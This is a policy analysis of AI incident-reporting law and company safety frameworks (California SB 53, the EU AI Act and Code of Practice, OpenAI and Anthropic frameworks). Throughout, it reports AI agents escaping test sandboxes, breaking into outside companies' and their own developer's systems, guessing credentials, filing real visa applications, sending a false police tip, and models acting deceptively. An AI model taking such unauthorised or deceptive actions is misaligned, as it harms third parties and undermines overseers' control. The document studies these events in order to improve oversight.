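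Legislators chose those words in 2025. The wording would have excluded a harmless escape or a theft of weights that injured nobody, even if nobody had ever trained a better model. Legislators had also foreseen the kind of danger involved in the breach, since their definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control. SB 1047 had defined a safety incident more broadly the year before. Most of this failure therefore came from narrow drafting. Technical change exposed the flaw sooner by producing an alarming event that injured nobody.

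California lacked a definition that clearly required OpenAI to report the attack. The deadline wasn't the problem, and the state had an agency to receive the report. If OpenAI realised its part in the attack between 16 and 21 July, a 15-day deadline would have fallen between 31 July and 5 August, after the company had told the public. Under a 72-hour deadline, if OpenAI had made the connection on 16 July, its report would have been due on the 19th, two days before it went public.

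### The incidents that followed

Other companies soon found similar cases. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems because a misconfigured test had given them internet access. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials, treating them as within the scope of the exercise.

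Some of the incidents did not involve hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a Claude model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, but the State Department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

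Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share. California's first annual summary may therefore contain very little, unless companies have been reporting events they didn't have to. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

These cases also show a weakness in deadlines that start with discovery. The false tip went to the police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline and the police would still have waited more than two months. A 72-hour deadline would have saved a few days at most. As companies run more agents, the time before anyone notices an incident is likely to matter more than the time allowed for reporting it,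 and the incident rules in SB 53 don't require developers to look for incidents.

A deadline would have helped more in Australia. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. It has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings without waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incidents, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Both delays were far longer than the 15 days California allows, but the state's deadline applies only to events that meet its legal definition.

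### The same facts in Europe

The EU's AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is broader than California's list, since it has no threshold of 50 victims or a billion dollars and doesn't require that the model deceived anyone. But the Hugging Face breach still fits the definition poorly, unless damage to a company's servers and data counts as serious harm to property. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

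The Code of Practice fits the breach much better. Its five-day tier lists cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and its reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, including testing. On the Code's wording alone, OpenAI would have owed a report within five days of learning that its models were involved. But the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict, so a company could argue that a cyberattack has to be a serious incident under the Act before the five-day tier applies. According to Fischer and Presta, the European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

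If that argument succeeded, the breach would be only a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't require its own report, and it appears in a report on another serious incident only as supporting information, when the developer has found a pattern through "post-market monitoring". That monitoring begins when a model goes on the market, which reflects an old assumption that the danger lies in released models. Near misses with an unreleased research model could therefore go unreported.

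OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first test of how the rules are enforced. The European system got further than California's partly because OpenAI chose to report and partly because officials could ask for more information when the report was inadequate. A cautious company will often report when a definition is broad but uncertain. Under California's definition, a company that stays silent has a much stronger defence.

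Reporting rules may also run into trouble over how to identify the cause of an incident. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the Commission's draft guidance on a related reporting duty assumes one agent, one event and a simple line from cause to harm. At Hugging Face, one agent found working credentials, another gained deeper access the next day, and hundreds more joined in. It would be simple to report which model caused the harm, but not which agent did.

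### Proposals for a better definition

Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting duty on what the government could learn from a report. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Any event involving loss of control or deception would have to be reported, but events involving neither could also qualify. They argue that a duty this broad is reasonable as long as the report is short, and would keep narrower definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

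The word "unexpected" should go out of date slowly because its meaning changes with what people know. A fiftieth escape from a sandbox may not be unexpected in the way the first was. But a company can also avoid a report by saying that it had expected trouble. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting an agency refine the list by regulation as some kinds of event become familiar.

On 21 August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web reports that the company wanted developers to monitor their models for any behaviour that might get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's definition of this behaviour is clear, but it covers little beyond the kind of breach that had just embarrassed the company.

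The federal government produced a broader definition in October. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. Events caused mainly by an attacker, for instance by slipping hidden instructions to the model, don't count. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

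The definitions give different answers for the events of 2026. These are judgements from the published facts, not official findings.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | Federal guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| The same agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems | Arguable | No, since there is no third party | Yes |
| Gemini's entry into three companies' systems | Probably not | Probably | Unclear, since the model thought it had permission |
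| Twenty real visa applications | No | No | Probably |
| A false tip to the police | No | No | Probably |

OpenAI's wording leaves out the second event, even though the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes it alongside the attack on Hugging Face. For anyone worried about losing control of AI, models that break into their own developer's systems are at least as alarming as those that break into someone else's.

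The federal definition is the best of the three for now, but the word "uninstructed" may go out of date. It is easy to apply when a person gives an agent a narrow task. If companies tell future agents to run a research programme and use their own judgement, it will be much harder to say which of the agents' actions were uninstructed. The part about compromising the operator's controls should last longer, because operators will presumably keep setting limits of some kind.

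The guidance is voluntary, but SB 53 could give it legal force. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document that aims to reduce catastrophic risk and has incident reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's own rule. If the developer then fails to follow the document, it violates SB 53. If the October guidance qualified, California could enforce a much wider definition without amending the statute. But developers have to opt in, and few would volunteer for a stricter duty unless it saved them from filing a second set of reports.

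California's officials have no general power to change what counts as an incident, and the yearly review of SB 53 doesn't cover this definition. But New York's new office can make rules under RAISE, so it might clarify what counts as loss of control or a deceptive technique. It probably couldn't remove the injury requirement, because that is in the statute.

In Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September, Newsom asked officials to advise by 16 November on updating the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and specifically those that large developers had recently reported. Two days after that deadline, he announced a recommendation to expand incident reporting, which the legislature still has to turn into law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has meanwhile opened an investigation into the breach, and his investigation doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had a duty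 to report it.

If legislators base a new definition on one summer's incidents, they could list sandbox escapes and break-ins, as OpenAI's wording does, and find next year that the worrying events look more like the visa applications. A general definition with examples would be safer, especially if an agency could add to the examples.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on the same day as Newsom's order, would require developers to report near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on what data developers must preserve. Such data rules would have been useful at OpenAI, where most of the transcripts were missing small parts of an agent's activity.

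Reporting deadlines don't help when developers can't see what their models are doing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might never learn of it, and the model could be far below the 10^26 threshold. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that doesn't rely on frontier developers.

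### Too many reports, too much cost, too little testing

A broad definition of an incident could produce more reports than people can read carefully. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments. Suppose a similar experiment launches 20,000 agents, and 1% of them get past some control without being told to. If each case counts as a separate incident, that experiment produces 200 reports. Most would describe minor cheating, which METR has found to be routine on its hardest tests, and readers could miss a report of the next attack on an outside company.

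The EU Code reduces this problem by letting developers combine reports of similar incidents that occur close together. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and they suggest that a company busy containing an attack send a bare notice first and a full account later. Sorting events this way complicates the rule, but it is better than excluding everything short of an injury.

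Cost is a weaker objection to reporting than to monitoring, which OpenAI's proposal also includes. Writing four short items costs almost nothing, but monitoring thousands of agents well enough to know what to write is expensive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such requirements could create a regulatory "moat" that protects large companies from smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it was asking for fewer state rules. California could limit the monitoring duty to large developers, as it already does with safety frameworks, and still ask every frontier developer to report what it finds.

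The objection about testing is harder to answer. OpenAI's test was dangerous partly because it was a serious attempt to measure what the models could do. If accidents in such tests lead to reports, and reports lead to lawsuits, a company may test less or avoid looking closely at the results. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Even Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

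Requiring companies to test would remove part of the incentive, because they couldn't avoid reports by skipping the evaluation. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. The European Commission already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal wonders whether that will hold in practice. The protection has to be limited, or a careless company could escape the consequences by reporting promptly. One way would be to bar lawyers from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records.

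Reports from victims avoid the problem, since a developer can't prevent them by testing or monitoring less. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and SB 53 already lets anyone send the state a report. But a report from the public must fit one of the same four categories, so Hugging Face would have had to show that somebody was injured, or that another company's unreleased model had deceived its developer.

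## Published safety frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to publish frontier AI frameworks that set out how they will look for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find one. Unlike incident reports, these are written before something goes wrong. The legal duty to comply with the published framework was new. The major American companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to follow such frameworks, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, but nobody could fine them for breaking that promise.

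### What the framework must cover

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the framework has to describe how the company approaches ten things:

1. Building national, international and industry standards into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them.
3. Applying safeguards based on those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
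5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure.
7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft.
8. Identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out.
10. Managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round oversight.

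SB 53 doesn't require a particular answer to any of these. A company that rarely uses outside assessors can describe its approach by saying so.

A company covered by SB 53 must review its safety framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could work under looser rules for a month before anyone outside knew. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, and it would probably be enough to say that competitors don't follow the rule being dropped.

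A ban on materially false or misleading statements supports the duty to comply. It covers all frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers' statements about following their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. Companies may redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

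### The European version

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice take on a similar but more detailed duty. Under Measure 1.1 of Samwald and colleagues' text, a company must divide its risks into tiers, say when it considers a risk acceptable, and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company must carry out this framework (Measure 1.2), keep it current (Measure 1.3), and show it to the AI Office (Measure 1.4).

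| | SB 53 | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the framework | No standard | At least "state-of-the-art" |
| Routine review | Once a year | Every 12 months after a model goes on the market |
| Earlier review | Only on criteria the company sets itself | When the company has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined |
| Record of changes | New version and justification within 30 days | Changelog saying what changed and why, with a version number and date |
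| Full text | The company keeps it for five years | The AI Office gets access within five business days |

The earlier review is the Code's best protection against going out of date. One of the listed grounds for this review is a material change in how the company develops models, if the company can reasonably foresee that the change will lead to unacceptable risk. Suppose a framework relies on staff reading a model's written reasoning, and the company plans to train a model that reasons mostly in internal numbers. The Code would require the company to reassess the framework once it could foresee that the safeguard would fail, whereas SB 53 would let it wait for the annual review unless its own framework said otherwise.

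Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for reassessment, even when they involve similar models from another company. If the attack on Hugging Face suggested that other signatories' models posed an unacceptable risk, those signatories should therefore have reassessed their own frameworks. In the reassessment, a company must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It must also list any times it didn't follow its framework and give the reasons.

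### Where the technical detail goes

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document meant to satisfy both laws. It sorts models into three tiers of danger for several kinds of risk. For loss of control, a model reaches the second tier when it can do the sustained work of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second tier when it can give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. The fixed year presumably stops the bar from rising as AI tools become common.

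These are technical specifications, and some will date quickly, such as the clause about people who monitor written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and says they may change substantially. It can rewrite them quickly, but SB 53 will still require it to have thresholds and explain how it assesses them. The statute leaves the content of those thresholds to the company.

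SB 53 requires a safety framework only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the framework OpenAI wrote to comply uses that threshold along with the EU's definition. OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it could still cover a dangerous model that is too small for the binding framework.

### Does it last only because it demands so little?

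A law that accepted any document would never go out of date, but it would be worthless. Several critics think SB 53 comes close to being such a law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the Act "vague" on safety, accountability and governance, and "partial" on security and transparency. It lists several gaps, including no power to prohibit a deployment, no duty to hire an independent auditor and no dedicated regulator.

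The frameworks were thin when SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. According to the study, scores this low may be natural, and a young industry will look bad beside aviation on almost any such test. The study came out in December 2025, before anyone had to comply with SB 53, so it measures what companies wrote without a legal duty, although the Act doesn't require them to write anything better.

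The penalty is small too. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

The duty still means something, because a company can break it. If a framework says "we will do X before release," the attorney general can check whether the company did X. The serious weakness is that a company can avoid the risk of breaking a promise by removing it or by never putting it in the legal document.

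### How companies loosen their commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have the strongest commitment of this kind. As Gallagher summarizes it, if a model reached a specified capability, Anthropic would put a specified safeguard in place or pause. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause development when the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

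Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave competition as a reason, telling *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules put enormous pressure on staff to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, since admitting otherwise could mean a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

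Karnofsky's argument also applies to legislation. If a statute ordered a pause at a given capability, every developer would face the same pressure, and the threat of a fine would add to it. A universal pause would address Kaplan's worry about rivals, at least where the law applies, but it would address Karnofsky's only if someone other than the company measured the capability.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. KQED reported the finding in July 2026.

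SB 53 did little to slow Anthropic's change. Shortly before the Act took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If the pause was never in the compliance framework, removing it from the voluntary policy did not trigger the 30-day rule or the duty to justify. If the pause had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it lawfully by publishing the change and the same reasons it gave for changing the voluntary policy.

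OpenAI also has two documents. The voluntary one is stricter about the most dangerous models.

| Company | Stronger commitment | Weaker commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Earlier scaling policy: put the required safeguard in place or pause | Version 3.0 (February 2026): no core commitment to pause development if it can't meet the thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (voluntary): at "critical" risk, "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Frontier Governance Framework (binding): if the remaining risk is too high, don't deploy the model without further safeguards |

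The binding text says that OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development" when the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that OpenAI might otherwise stop development. But an implied commitment to stop is much harder to enforce than an explicit commitment to "halt".

These examples suggest that making safety frameworks legally binding can lead companies to weaken them. Gallagher concludes that companies writing their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. The evidence doesn't go that far, since the frameworks still differ a good deal, but SB 53 gives a cautious lawyer good reason to advise writing less.

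### Avoiding a promise without changing it

A company can also keep its wording and interpret it narrowly. In August 2025 xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but anyone could see the conflict because the framework set a numerical limit.

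Google's case was less clear. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later said that it had carried out more. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, an AI watchdog that campaigns on such cases, and suspects that Google was running an unannounced model. Whether or not it was, more than doubling the score looks like a material increase in performance.

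A number written into a framework is more likely to go out of date than a general phrase, but it also makes a broken promise easier to spot. Since the company can change the number, an outdated one matters much less than it would in a statute. Companies may still prefer general phrases, which are safer for them in court.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a company had breached SB 53's duty to comply came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" risk for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

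According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project objected that OpenAI didn't seem to have put one set of those safeguards in place before release. The Preparedness Framework required these safeguards in case a "High" model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities.

OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, although it called the wording "ambiguous". It said the extra protections were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model hadn't shown that ability in its tests and that its internal experts agreed. But it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

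Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out the autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that the company should have clarified its rules before the release.

The outcome depended on what OpenAI's own sentence meant and on an ability that nobody could measure well. SB 53 clearly required the company to comply with its framework, but the technical uncertainty had moved from the statute into the framework, which the company was the first to interpret. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. Its exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith would also help a company whose reading was mistaken but defensible.

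The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and it has apparently announced no finding or penalty over the release. OpenAI's argument looked weaker after its models attacked Hugging Face over several days in July. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The July attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy five months earlier.

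The July attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached "critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Calvin and Johnston thought they probably had. Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because one test requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside the company knew how severe the flaws in this case were. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly but promised a technical report.

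### The missing risk tiers

The next allegation concerned the new legal framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released after May. The Midas Project counted at least three violations in the year. It pointed out that the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did apply to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, includes no assessment of loss of control. Forlini called that omission striking after the year's incidents with rogue agents. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

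The framework gives OpenAI more discretion than the allegation suggests. It says the company uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation. But SB 53 also requires a large developer, when it releases a model, to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for GPT-6 Astra, it should have published a summary of the results. If it made no such assessment, it would have to explain why a tier it had written only months earlier was inappropriate or impracticable.

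On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were strong. Under the unfair competition law, a broken promise can be evidence of deception whether or not it appears in a legal framework, so moving a strong promise into a voluntary document may protect a company less than its lawyers hope.

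Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost the company much more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab had found.

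### The model that OpenAI held back

Two weeks after the allegation about risk tiers, OpenAI did shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

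This is good evidence that safety standards written by companies can stop a release, but weak evidence that SB 53 works. Jain referred to the company's standards, and SB 53 sets no alignment standard that a model could fail. Releasing the model would have broken the duty to comply only if the published framework ruled it out, and OpenAI called the tiers closest to the problem exploratory.

The law may still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack and a public accusation of breaking SB 53, and the attorney general was investigating. It had good reason to be careful, and outsiders can't tell how much of its caution came from the Act, the investigation, worry about customers or real concern about the model. To separate these, we would need to know whether OpenAI would have made the same decision in a state without the law.

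The decision also concerned release, but under SB 53's fourth and tenth topics, a framework should cover extensive internal use as well. Shelving a product doesn't necessarily stop staff from using it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI had never released.

### Setting a minimum for the contents

If published frameworks have little substance, legislators could require more in them. Depending on what they require, this could bring technical detail back into the law.

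A statute could set many requirements for safety frameworks without mentioning a training method or a test. It could require each framework to state, for every threshold, what the company will do when a model crosses it, who decides, and what evidence that person must see. It could require companies to publish any loosening of their frameworks 30 days before it takes effect instead of up to 30 days afterwards. It could also direct courts to read ambiguous commitments in favour of reducing risk, much as the EU Code does for its own measures. These rules would have helped in the Codex dispute.

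A statute that specified which capabilities to test for, what score counts as dangerous or what safeguard must follow would have the same problems as the Chinese pass rate. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of such requirements is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't think companies should either.

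She borrows her alternative from accounting. In the United States, a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules that companies' accounts must follow, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which government would set the outcomes and license private bodies to compete in developing ways of achieving them. Either system would need detailed technical rules, but experts could revise them without waiting for a legislature. Either would also need a new institution, and the companies best able to staff it are the ones it would regulate.

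The EU Code's "state-of-the-art" requirement is a less burdensome compromise. It should discourage a company from weakening its framework below what others are doing. But if all the leading companies loosen the same promise, the state of the art may drop too.

### Independent audits

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 lacks a systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely support this objection. A small nonprofit made the two main allegations by comparing published documents, and it could see only what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

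Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to CSIS, California legislators added a clause on outside checks to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York's RAISE lost its version after fierce opposition. California has since partly reversed its decision. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes new laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

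A common worry is that nobody knows how to audit frontier AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, says that the framework's audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist and will take years to build. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Scientific American's Krywko likewise warns that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

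How much this matters depends on the auditor's job. To check whether a company followed its framework, an auditor needs records, interviews and access to the people who approved a release. The auditor has to establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the right committee saw the results, and whether the safeguards were switched on before launch. These checks would still work for a model with a completely new architecture, so requiring a compliance audit is a process rule that should last well. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the auditors to financial accounting firms, which is a fair comparison for this part of their work.

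Judging whether the framework is good enough is much harder. The auditor would need a standard for dangerous capabilities and effective safeguards, and that standard would reintroduce the technical detail. The statute wouldn't have to contain this detail, but somebody would have to keep it current.

The easier audit also has limits. As Gallagher points out, an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its thin compliance framework would probably say yes. In the Codex case, an auditor could have quickly established which safeguards were missing, but would then have had to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant and whether the model had an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure. Under a yearly audit, a company could release a model in February and not get the verdict until the following January, after several newer models had replaced it. An audit at each major release would be more useful,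 at least for promises about what a company will do before launch.

### Verification by the state

The November 2026 Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues favours a "trust but verify" approach. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies could check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well the practices work. The study lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California has to make early.

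This keeps technical detail out of the statute, but it requires a right to see the evidence and staff who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Without a clear right, officials may struggle to get the evidence. In a complaint, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An office that has to go to court for each set of documents can't check many frameworks in a year.

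The EU's rule on access would be easy to copy. SB 53 already requires a company to keep, for five years, the unredacted text of anything it publishes. A duty to give that text to the state within five business days would add almost no cost and would let officials read the commitments in full before a dispute began. To find out whether the company had kept them, officials would also need evidence such as the test results, approvals and records that the framework refers to. A right to inspect these could also be written without technical terms, because the company's own document would determine what officials could ask for. A company could then limit what officials could inspect by writing a vaguer framework, so this right would work best alongside minimum requirements for the framework's contents.

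If California does specify how detailed a framework must be, the safest place to do so is in guidance that officials can replace. This year's template could include a question about the tests a company uses to detect hidden reasoning, and officials could drop that question once models no longer reason in text. If the question were in the statute, it would stay there until the legislature removed it.

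## Documentation of models

A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, so outsiders depend on what the company writes about each model to learn what it did about that one. California requires a short public transparency report. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice prepare two much longer documents, one about how they built the model and one about its risks.

### What the company has to write

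AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires every frontier developer that deploys a new frontier model to publish the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their frameworks. They can put all this in the system card, the longer report that leading developers already publish with a new model.

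None of the seven facts is technical. The developer doesn't even have to publish the model's training compute, which determines whether SB 53 covers the model.

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* is far more technical. It has fields for the architecture (in about 20 words), the number of parameters, the training time, the computation and energy used, the origin and quantity of the data, and the reasons for the main design choices. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a company must have this information ready when it puts any general-purpose model on the market, though many open-source models are exempt. The AI Office sees it only on request. Companies that build products on the model get a less detailed version without having to ask.

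The second European document, the Safety and Security Model Report, applies only to models that pose systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues' text requires the company to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, report its test results, and describe its safeguards and their limitations. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work.

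### Fields that assume today's methods

| Field | Required by | What could undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended uses or restrictions on use | SB 53 and the EU form | Very little, though a general agent may have almost any use |
| Types of output | SB 53 and the EU form | Agents, whose commands to other software mostly count as text |
| Release date | SB 53 and the EU form | Models that change continuously or never come out |
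| Risk assessments and their results | SB 53 (in summary) and the Model Report | Poor assessments, whatever the architecture |
| Number of parameters | EU form | Architectures in which size is a poor guide to ability |
| Training time | EU form | Training that never stops |
| Number of training data points | EU form | Models that learn mostly from their own attempts at tasks |
| Computation for a sample task | EU form | Models that vary how long they reason |

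Some of the technical fields are already awkward. National regulators and companies that build on a model see its size only as a range, and the top range is "more than 1 trillion" parameters, so they couldn't distinguish a model with 1.1 trillion from one with 50 trillion. The top range for training time is more than six months, so a company that trained its model continuously would soon tick that box and never have to change it.

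The figure for the computation a model uses when it runs doesn't reflect how long the model usually reasons before it answers, although longer reasoning may make it much more capable. The company picks a sample task, and the suggested task on the form is generating 100,000 tokens. For the imaginary model B, with 800 billion parameters, that takes about 2 × 800 billion × 100,000 = 1.6 × 10^17 operations.

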